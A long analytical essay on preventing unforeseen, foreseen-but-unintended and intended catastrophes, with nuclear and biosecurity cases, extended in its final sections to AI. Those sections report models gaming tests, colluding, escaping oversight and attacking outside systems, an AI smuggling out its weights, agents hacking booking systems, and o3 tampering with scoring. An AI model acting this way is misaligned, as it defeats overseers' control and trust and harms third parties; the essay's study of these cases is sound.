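Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by whether people foresaw or intended the harm because they expect each kind to call for different prevention. Nuclear weapons and dangerous germs are a good test because governments have spent decades guarding them against both accidents and attacks. If they are right, a measure that works against one kind of harm should do much less against the others.

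### Preparing for the unknown

Measures against unforeseen harm either look for new dangers or limit the damage from whatever turns up.

Horizon scanning is the usual way to look for unforeseen harms. In a typical scan, specialists each propose developments that most of their colleagues have not noticed. They score one another's proposals for novelty and importance, discuss them, and score them again. Conservation scientists have run such a scan every year since 2009. Their first list of 15 topics included microplastics and meat grown from cells, both of which became prominent over the next decade.

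However, marine biologists had been writing about microplastics for years before that scan. The scan brought a known problem to more people's attention, which is useful, because somebody had warned of many of the disasters later called unforeseen. The microplastics example is weaker evidence that scanning can find dangers nobody knows about.

Another approach is to try new things on a small scale and expand only if nothing goes wrong. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers a new drug called TGN1412. Animals had tolerated doses about 500 times larger, but within hours all six men were seriously ill. They survived, and nobody else took the drug. The trial's small size limited an unforeseen harm, but the harm could have been smaller if the doctors had not started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, too quickly for the first man's reaction to protect the others.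 Researchers now usually treat one person and wait before treating the next.

Small trials can miss rare harms. If n people take a drug and none is badly hurt, the true rate of harm, p, could still be as high as the value at which this result would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A drug trial of 1,000 people with no serious harm leaves open a rate of 3 in 1,000. If 100 million people took the drug, it might seriously harm 300,000 of them. Trials also miss harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos. They are no help if the first mistake could be irreversible, as with mirror bacteria, because a single one that escaped could multiply.

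For experiments like that, the only prevention left is general precaution, which means taking care before anyone knows what the danger is. After the first Moon landing in 1969, NASA quarantined the astronauts for about three weeks in case they had brought back germs. But the recovery team had already opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific, so any germs could have got out before the quarantine began. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so we will never know whether the quarantine would have worked. I suspect lapses like the open hatch are common, because people rarely take full care over a danger they think is remote.

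### Designing against known accidents

Against a known danger, engineers can use fail-safe devices, such as the brakes that grip a lift's rails if the cable snaps.

Soviet missile forces used a similar idea. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, their equipment physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime until the country's leaders sent a separate "preliminary command". The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

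Biologists cannot make a virus harmless when a glove tears, so they rely mainly on containment, with sealed rooms, filtered air and protective suits. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) collected 71 incidents involving germs that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. Only about half a dozen were deliberate or alleged to be. Most were accidents in research laboratories, often with simple causes such as a needle through a glove. A Russian scientist died of Ebola that way in 2004. The same year, two researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the virus spread outside the laboratory and killed the mother of one of them.

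Better equipment helped less than its designers hoped. In 2006 a professor at Texas A&M University invented a "foolproof" chamber for experiments with airborne germs. A researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning it, and the chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year. Some infections remain unexplained. Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham who died of smallpox in 1978, worked a floor above the smallpox laboratory and seems never to have entered it.

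The dataset does not show how often such accidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. But the dataset does support the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) that even very well-designed laboratories cannot rule out an escape, because human error causes so many of the accidents.

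### Paying for damage

Liability gives organisations a reason to spend money on safety, because they have to pay for the harm they cause. This works less well for catastrophes, because the damages can be more than an organisation is able to pay.

Suppose a laboratory worth $100 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year, but the laboratory can lose only what it is worth, so its own average loss is $100,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $200,000 a year on a filter, even one that would prevent nearly every such epidemic.

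Compulsory insurance would correct this if insurers charged for the full danger, but no insurer could pay a trillion dollars either. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant owners to have insurance and caps what they must pay after an accident. Companies might not have built the plants without the cap, but it leaves the public carrying much of the risk of the worst accidents.

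### Two treaties

When many people contribute to a harm, suing each of them is impractical, and governments may need a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful example. Its members cut production of CFCs in stages, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, and later paid poorer members to switch to substitutes. The trade restrictions and payments made joining more attractive than staying out. Every country has ratified the treaty, members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

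It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels have far more producers and are harder to replace, so the same design might not work for the climate.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has done worse. It bans a harm that someone would have to intend, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept making weapons. In 1979, workers at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk removed a filter for cleaning, and because of a misunderstanding nobody put it back. Anthrax escaped and killed more than 100 people, according to Manheim and Lewis.

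The difference between the treaties may have as much to do with what outsiders can detect as with what members want, so it may not mean that treaties suit unintended harms better than intended ones. Countries have cheated on the Montreal Protocol too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists far away can measure CFCs in the air. A weapons plant is harder to detect because it can look like a vaccine factory.

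### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He began with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where in 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel misled the operators by suggesting that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable, but nobody had planned for the combination.

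Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable. One is "interactive complexity", where parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. The other is "tight coupling", where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to fix a timetable mistake before it causes further problems, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

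Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Better management may not help either, because complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict procedures, and it is hard to have both. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power and to restrict some genetic research, but to keep flying aeroplanes and make them safer.

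Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that would be expected to have many accidents but had very few. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, a young crew with high turnover lands jets in quick succession on a crowded deck. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, and constant training. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something wrong.

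Perrow claimed that organisations cannot reduce accidents to zero, and the Berkeley group showed that good organisations can make them rare. Both could be right. Making accidents rare is enough for crashes on a flight deck, but it may not be enough for nuclear war.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives, even though this should have been an easy case for the Berkeley view. The nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation.

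Several false alarms came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove towards the runway to stop them from taking off.

Sagan also examined the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule air base in Greenland. The bomber was there as a safety measure. Its crew watched over the warning radar at Thule so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, it could find out whether the cause was an attack or a fault. But this backup also created a new way for the system to fail. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once and might have suspected an attack.

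Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. Supporters of the Berkeley view can reply that none of these incidents led to war, partly because other safeguards worked. That is true, but a long run without disaster is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Then

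chance of avoiding one for 77 years = 0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 46 per cent

If the yearly risk were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing this record would be about 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent but hardly any against 1 per cent, which would still be far too high.

### False alarms and readiness to retaliate

The faster a country can retaliate against a nuclear attack, the less an enemy gains by striking first, but the less time there is to discover that a warning was false.

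On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. Officers contacted the radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and determined in about eight minutes that the alarm was false.

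The episode supports both theories. A second source of information exposed the mistake, as the Berkeley researchers would have hoped. But a test tape had already caused a false report at a New Jersey radar station during the Cuban crisis, and that lesson had still not been learned 17 years later. More false warnings followed in 1980, some from worn-out computer chips. B-52 crews had already started their engines in response to a false warning when Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sent President Carter a memo about the problem. Time describes the memo as saying that misleading warnings would happen from time to time, but that there was no chance of anyone taking irretrievable action because of them.

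The best-known Soviet case came on the night of 25 September 1983, when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) explains that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because five missiles were far too few for a first strike and the system could not identify their trails. He reported it as a false alarm.

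Podvig's research weakens the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation, and even then the leaders could decide not to respond. An alarm might have persuaded them to send the preliminary command, which was not an order to launch.

Still, people's judgement has mattered. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes a series of close calls since 1945. The Hindu counts 13 in the report and notes that individuals sometimes averted disaster by disobeying their instructions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on strict routines to prevent accidents.

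How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Take a system that never misses a real attack and gives one serious false alarm every five years, and suppose a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. Then

chance that an alarm is real ≈ 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.2) ≈ 0.5 per cent

Now suppose that during one week of a crisis, leaders put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. The chance of a false alarm in any given week is only about 0.4 per cent, so

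chance that an alarm is real ≈ 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.004) ≈ 96 per cent

If the leaders wrongly expect an attack, they will believe a false alarm just when their forces are most ready to act on it. This is why the tension of 1983 worries historians. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) reports that an American advisory board later concluded a NATO exercise that autumn may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

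A country can reduce the conflict between deterrence and accident prevention by building forces that would survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders could wait before launching because they would still be able to retaliate after an attack. Protecting missiles therefore served both aims, while keeping vulnerable missiles ready to launch on a warning serves deterrence at the expense of accident prevention.

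Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on a warning. Podvig thinks Russia may have included this to keep attackers uncertain, and doubts that launching on a warning has become the preferred option.

### Keeping attackers out

Attackers adapt, so defences against them cannot rely on any one barrier. Governments try to keep dangerous materials from attackers, notice their preparations, and convince them that an attack would fail or bring punishment.

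Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money than most terrorist groups, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s. The attempts failed, probably because the cult lacked technical skill. Manheim and Lewis stress that hardly anyone had been trying to stop it. Investigators learned of the biological attempts only after the cult's successful chemical attack.

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI traced the letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before he could stand trial. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, locks and passes could not have kept him out, because his job gave him access and expertise.

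The only bioterrorism deaths that Manheim and Lewis record involved a germ from a state programme and a researcher who worked there. They conclude that training many scientists to grow such germs for defence may create a bigger threat than it guards against, and they would train fewer. The argument rests on very few cases, and skills that Aum lacked in 1993 may be easier to acquire now. Still, vetting insiders seems to deserve as much attention as keeping outsiders away.

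### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is aimed mostly at outsiders. Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it from a written sequence, and a screener compares each order with sequences from dangerous germs. The company also checks the customer's identity. Screening was voluntary in the United States for years, even after a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper checks in 2006 (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

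On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and verify their customers.
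- The government's standards institute, NIST, will test the screening software.
- New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- An offender can lose funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that an estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Two bills before Congress could extend screening to the whole market.

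Other countries are behind. Britain's 2024 guidance remains voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Ministers had held only a first debate on the proposal by June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027. China has no national policy, though some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily.

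The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous ones in realistic tests. If both figures were met exactly and an attacker chose a supplier at random, the chance of stopping the order would be

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

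If an attacker knew which suppliers did not screen, the chance of screening catching his order would be close to zero. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that published information should not make it easy to identify the weak suppliers. A careless laboratory that orders something dangerous by mistake is not looking for a weak supplier, so the chance of catching its order would stay at 72 per cent whether or not a list of those suppliers was public.

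### Detection and punishment

Deterrence requires governments to find out who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives attribution its own chapter, alongside detection and response. Attribution can be slow. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters case. Threats of punishment also mean little to an attacker who expects to die.

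Resilience may also deter attacks. If hospitals could contain an outbreak quickly, a terrorist who wanted mass casualties would have less to gain from starting one. Unlike a threat to retaliate, this ability would be just as useful if the outbreak began with an accident, such as a torn glove in a laboratory.

### The returning influenza of 1977

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus reappeared after about twenty years and infected millions of people. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. Manheim and Lewis consider it almost certain that people introduced it.

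The researchers do not know how the virus began infecting people. A live vaccine may have infected them by accident, the virus may have escaped from a laboratory, or someone may have released it on purpose. The dataset lists the event as an accident, although the discussion leaves open the possibility of deliberate release. Safer trials would have prevented infection from a vaccine, and better containment would have prevented a laboratory escape, but neither would have stopped an attacker.

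The people responsible may not have known either, because a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone noticing. One suggestion is that the swine flu scare of 1976 had renewed scientists' interest in old H1N1 strains, in which case precautions against swine flu may have helped to start another epidemic.

### Openness, secrecy and blame

Preventing accidents often depends on sharing information, but stopping attackers often requires withholding it. Soviet officials kept quiet about a 1975 accident near Leningrad at a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, so the operators at Chernobyl had less chance to learn about the design's weaknesses before their own reactor exploded in 1986.

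Laboratories face a version of this problem. In one report that Manheim and Lewis use, the authorities had blacked out the name of the germ involved, so another laboratory could still learn how the accident happened without learning where to find a dangerous sample. Redaction works when the lesson is about a needle, but less well when it is about a faulty lock, because people who need to repair similar locks need the same details as people who want to open them.

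Blame causes a related conflict. Chernov and Sornette studied disasters in which people concealed dangers because they feared blame, and Manheim and Lewis see the same fear in laboratories. A worker who reports an accident may be blamed even if she took every precaution, her laboratory may lose its funding, and her government may be embarrassed.

In American aviation, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator will generally waive penalties for inadvertent violations. This protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. It is one of the clearest cases where distinguishing intended from unintended harm helps prevention, because leniency helps people learn from mistakes but would only help a saboteur.

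Nobody may know at first which kind of event has happened. Manheim and Lewis list several cases of missing specimens, including anthrax at Texas A&M in 2003. Someone may have mislaid or stolen such a sample. Before it finds out which, the laboratory has to decide whether to promise leniency.

Research for defence can also cause accidents. The American weapons programme recorded 423 infections among its workers between 1943 and 1969. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the United States greatly expanded research on germs that terrorists might use, and Manheim and Lewis think it plausible that this extra work, perhaps rushed, led to more accidents. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that it had mistakenly sent live anthrax to several American states and an airbase in South Korea (Nautilus, *Infected Monkeys and Other Cautionary Tales from the Biolab*, 2015).

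### Measures that help with all three

Some measures work well against one kind of harm and poorly against the others, as we would expect if each kind needed its own prevention. Other measures help regardless of what people knew or intended.

| Measure | Unforeseen harm | Foreseen-but-unintended harm | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Can find the danger | Little help once people know | May reveal new weapons, or suggest them |
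| Sealed laboratories | Help if the germ cannot pass the seal | Help, but people still make mistakes | Little help against an insider |
| Liability and insurance | Help only if someone suspects a danger | Help up to what the owner or insurer can pay | Little effect on people who accept ruin |
| DNA screening | Misses sequences nobody knows are dangerous | Can catch a careless order | Makes a known germ harder to obtain |
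| Threat of retaliation | No help | No help, and raises the danger of a false alarm | Deters some attackers |
| Vaccines and hospitals | Help if doctors can adapt them quickly | Help | Help, and may deter an attack |
| Fewer dangerous laboratories | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues for shared measures in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a news report on the American screening policy. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a man-made one. But vaccines and hospitals save lives only once people are falling ill, so they cannot replace measures that stop an outbreak from starting.

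Closing dangerous laboratories acts earlier, though it may also slow the research that produces vaccines. Which ones to close still depends on whether the harm to be prevented is accidental or deliberate. If each of 100 laboratories has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak, closing any 50 lowers the yearly chance of at least one leak from about 63 to 39 per cent. But closing the 50 best-guarded laboratories would leave a theft as likely as before.

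## Whose knowledge and intention count when an AI system acts?

When a virus escapes from a laboratory, investigators can ask what the staff knew and wanted. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can do damage through steps that no person chose. Critch and Russell, like Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, would still ask only what the people who made it knew and wanted. The answer helps show what those people could have done earlier, but is less useful for choosing safeguards once the system is running.

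Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid causes a blackout. If it overloaded a worn-out cable it did not know about, it needs better information. If it cut the power to stop engineers from switching it off, better information might only make it more dangerous.

### Four cases

A person may or may not intend the harm, and in either case the AI system may act against what it represents as its developers' wishes. A system represents those wishes if it has information about them that can affect what it does, whether or not it is conscious.

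| | The AI does not recognise the harm | The AI acts against what it represents as its developers' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends harm** | An attacker gets help from a system that misses the purpose | An attacker and an AI system both work towards the harm |
| **No person intends harm** | The system makes a mistake | The system causes harm in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it |

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example of a system that misses the purpose of a request. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, did a routine job on a text about making an explosive, but refused the same job when the user's message named the explosive. The user was a researcher and meant no harm, but an attacker could have made the same request.

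A serious case of harm that no person wanted occurred in July 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how models that OpenAI was training exploited one of its internal software systems for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, then got onto the internet and attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. They were apparently trying to cheat on the tests OpenAI had set them.

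OpenAI did not know until after the crash that its models were working together to break into its software. The later attack on Hugging Face therefore looks more like a foreseen-but-unintended harm than the first break-in does, although OpenAI may not have expected the models to reach other companies. The models could have been pursuing the same aim throughout those weeks.

OpenAI may not be the only company with this problem. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes in its *Progress Report* (2026) a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

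Mistakes that neither a person nor a system intends are much more familiar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind paper led by Rohin Shah, mentions an AI system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and suggested using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.

The DeepMind paper gives only a hypothetical example of a case in which a person and an AI system both intend harm. An AI system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If police arrested the criminal, the system could still look for another accomplice. In a less dramatic version, a model would recognise what a hacker is planning and help him, although it has the information that its developers forbid this.

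### DeepMind's four areas

Shah and his co-authors group risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because they think this largely determines what will prevent the harm.

| Area | What people want | What the AI knows | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user wants harm and the developer does not | It may or may not recognise the harm | Train it to refuse, restrict access, monitor users, protect the weights from theft |
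| Misalignment | The developer does not want the harm | It "knows" that the developer does not | Supervise training better, then monitor the system and limit its permissions |
| Mistakes | Neither the user nor the developer wants the harm | It does not know that harm will follow | Improve its abilities, check its actions, release it in stages, keep it out of extreme-stakes decisions |
| Structural risks | Nobody needs to want the harm | No single system is at fault | New norms and institutions |

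To prevent misuse, DeepMind first tests whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it could, the company adds safeguards and asks its own testers to break them. The testers may get advantages that an attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the much greater effort an attacker might put in.

A company needs two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the system to pursue the right aims, which is difficult if people can't tell whether its work is good. DeepMind suggests asking two copies of a model to find flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge learns of mistakes she would have missed. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the system like an employee who may be disloyal, giving it access only to what it needs and watching what it does.

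DeepMind thinks severe harm from mistakes is less likely, because ordinary safety engineering works well against them. For example, when software controlled the cooling in a data centre, a check on each of its decisions kept the building within safe limits. DeepMind makes two exceptions. Armed forces might rush a system into use because they fear a rival, and an AI scientist might invent something like mirror bacteria without realising the danger.

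The areas can overlap, and Shah and his co-authors say they are not meant as a strict classification. A model that recognises the hacker's plan and helps him falls under both misuse and misalignment, so a developer would probably want measures against both.

### What the AI "knows"

The difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on whether the system knows that it is causing harm its developers would not want. The DeepMind paper uses "know" broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. The paper calls this an intrinsic reason. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world, as when a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

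This makes some surprising cases count as misalignment. One is a program that rejects minorities' loan applications because it has learned a biased pattern. Another is a trading system whose trainers reward it for profits and punish it for insider trading only when they catch it. The paper suggests that such a system might come to "honestly believe" its trades are legitimate. If a human trader believed that, we would probably call him careless or badly taught, but we wouldn't say he knowingly broke the rules.

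The broad definition makes more sense as a guide to prevention. Someone who examined the loan program closely enough could find the bias, but no examination of the joking system would reveal the funeral. DeepMind's distinction separates harms that overseers could prevent by understanding the system from harms that require them to understand its surroundings. It is less useful for separating foreseen from unforeseen harm, because a system can "know" something in this sense without expecting anything.

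*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's summary of the paper, gives a simpler example of misalignment. Someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the booking system to get seats that other people have already taken. The customer may never have considered this possibility, so the harm would be unforeseen to her, but it could hardly be unforeseen to the developers, who have published the example. The system's own information matters too, because a system that could recognise hacking as unwelcome needs different treatment from one that could not.

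Dragan and colleagues use "accidents" for the third area, which the paper calls "mistakes". Their sense of the word is much narrower than in the split between accidents and misuse, where accidents would include the hacked cinema.

### What "intend" could mean for a machine

An AI system can know that its developers would object to a harm without aiming at that harm. Bratman identified intention by how it shapes a person's plans, and researchers have tried to express similar ideas in mathematics that also applies to machines.

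*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a definition of intention based on what an agent believes about the effects of its actions and how much it values each result. The agent intends to affect an outcome if it would lose its reason to act were that outcome settled anyway. Ward and colleagues built on this definition, proposing that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action at least as good as the one it chose.

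In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payment is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 30, and his regret about the car costs him 10. Then

value of starting the fire = 100 − 30 − 10 = 60

We test whether he intended a result by imagining that it would happen even without his fire, then asking whether doing nothing would be at least as good as 60.

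| Result that happens anyway | Value of doing nothing | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays him | 100 | Yes |
| Lightning destroys the garage, so the insurer pays | 100 − 30 = 70 | Yes, as a means |
| Someone else destroys Alice's car | −10 | No |

Bob intends to lose his garage, even though he dislikes losing it, because he needs the loss to get the money. He foresees the damage to Alice's car but doesn't intend it. The calculation gives the same answers as Duff's question about whether the plan would have failed without the harm, and it doesn't require Bob to have feelings. We could run it for an AI system if we knew what the system believed and valued.

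Intention is harder to test for when a plan has two aims. In another example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test groups of outcomes, looking for the smallest group that would remove his reason to act if those outcomes were certain to happen anyway.

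Their definition does not settle the problem of closeness, because the answer can depend on how someone describes the situation. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it into one man, whose body will stop it. The bystander intends only to hit the man if we describe hitting him and killing him as separate events, but she intends to kill him if we describe them as one event. A company could similarly make its AI system look innocent by choosing a convenient description.

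### Testing for intention

Nobody can simply look up what a large AI model values, so Ward and colleagues suggest a behavioural test. Researchers guarantee an outcome and watch whether the system then acts differently. If it does, that outcome was probably part of its reason for the original action.

They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained an AI player to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The player had learned to go to the end of the level, which made it seem to be after the coin. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end as before, so collecting the coin was not what it intended. A player trained with coins in many different places did change course.

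GPT-4 gave a reassuring result in another test. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered his question about aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had intended to get him medical help, since its reply changed once that help was guaranteed.

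The explosives example gave a less clear result. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user said he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 stopped helping. On a simple reading of the test, this means GPT-4 had intended him to learn how. Ward and colleagues doubt this, because the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until then, in which case the harm was unintended. Or it may have recognised the subject all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was named, in which case the harm may have been intended. The replies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

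The behavioural test can also attribute intention to almost anything. A thermostat passes because it turns off the heating if someone warms the room by other means. Ward and colleagues say the test is more appropriate the more a system behaves as if it were choosing the best way to reach a goal, and they admit it is unclear how far language models do this. Whether a system strictly fails the test may matter less for prevention than its tendency to find new ways to reach the same result, which makes a thief or a misaligned agent hard to stop.

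### An agent without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) would avoid the question. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they argue that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. Much of the law depends on what a person intended, so a company might escape liability by using a machine that lacks intentions.

One proposed solution is for courts to presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another is for courts to ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the system took reasonable care. Either way, people and companies are responsible. For example, a financial adviser who replaces her staff with software would still owe her clients the same care.

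Someone might ask a language model to list a public figure's crimes, and the model might invent several. American law protects people who make false statements about a public figure unless they knew the statements were false or were reckless about their truth. It makes little sense to ask whether the model was reckless. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a badly designed product and ask whether its makers had tested it properly, filtered harmful material and warned users. They would also hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse. A person who made the request in order to spread lies would still face the ordinary rules because he, unlike the model, has intentions.

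They also explain why the law considers people's state of mind. If speakers were liable for every honest mistake, many would stay silent about matters the public ought to hear about. A language model does not become too frightened to speak, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

Their approach works well for deciding who pays, and it prevents a company from defending itself by arguing about its software's mental states, which its own engineers may not understand. But presuming that a system intends whatever it could foresee removes the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, as Sidgwick's broad definition did. An engineer who has to prevent the next incident still needs that distinction to judge whether the system will look for a way around the repair.

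Newer work suggests that courts may not always be able to find a responsible person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that companies and other non-human legal persons have always acted through people whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes act when no such person can be identified. She argues that making the agents legal persons would be neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this.

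Gervais and Nay (2026) also avoid legal personhood in *The Phantom Agent*, but would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a set of factors. They draw on experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and developed new strategies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would act earlier, by designing agents to obey the laws that bind people. This would help most when an agent is about to do something illegal that its user never asked for, such as hacking into a cinema.

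### Models that cheat on tests

Since Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024, researchers have found AI systems doing things that the systems themselves classify as unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests on programming and AI research tasks, mostly with OpenAI's o3. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a faster program. Instead, o3 copied the right answer from the scoring software and interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

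How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see how the scoring worked. On one task it eventually cheated in every run. These figures may be too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed some cheating that the other caught.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the faster program matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did match the user's intent. METR also added instructions to one task and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat.

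| Instruction added | Plans to cheat, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

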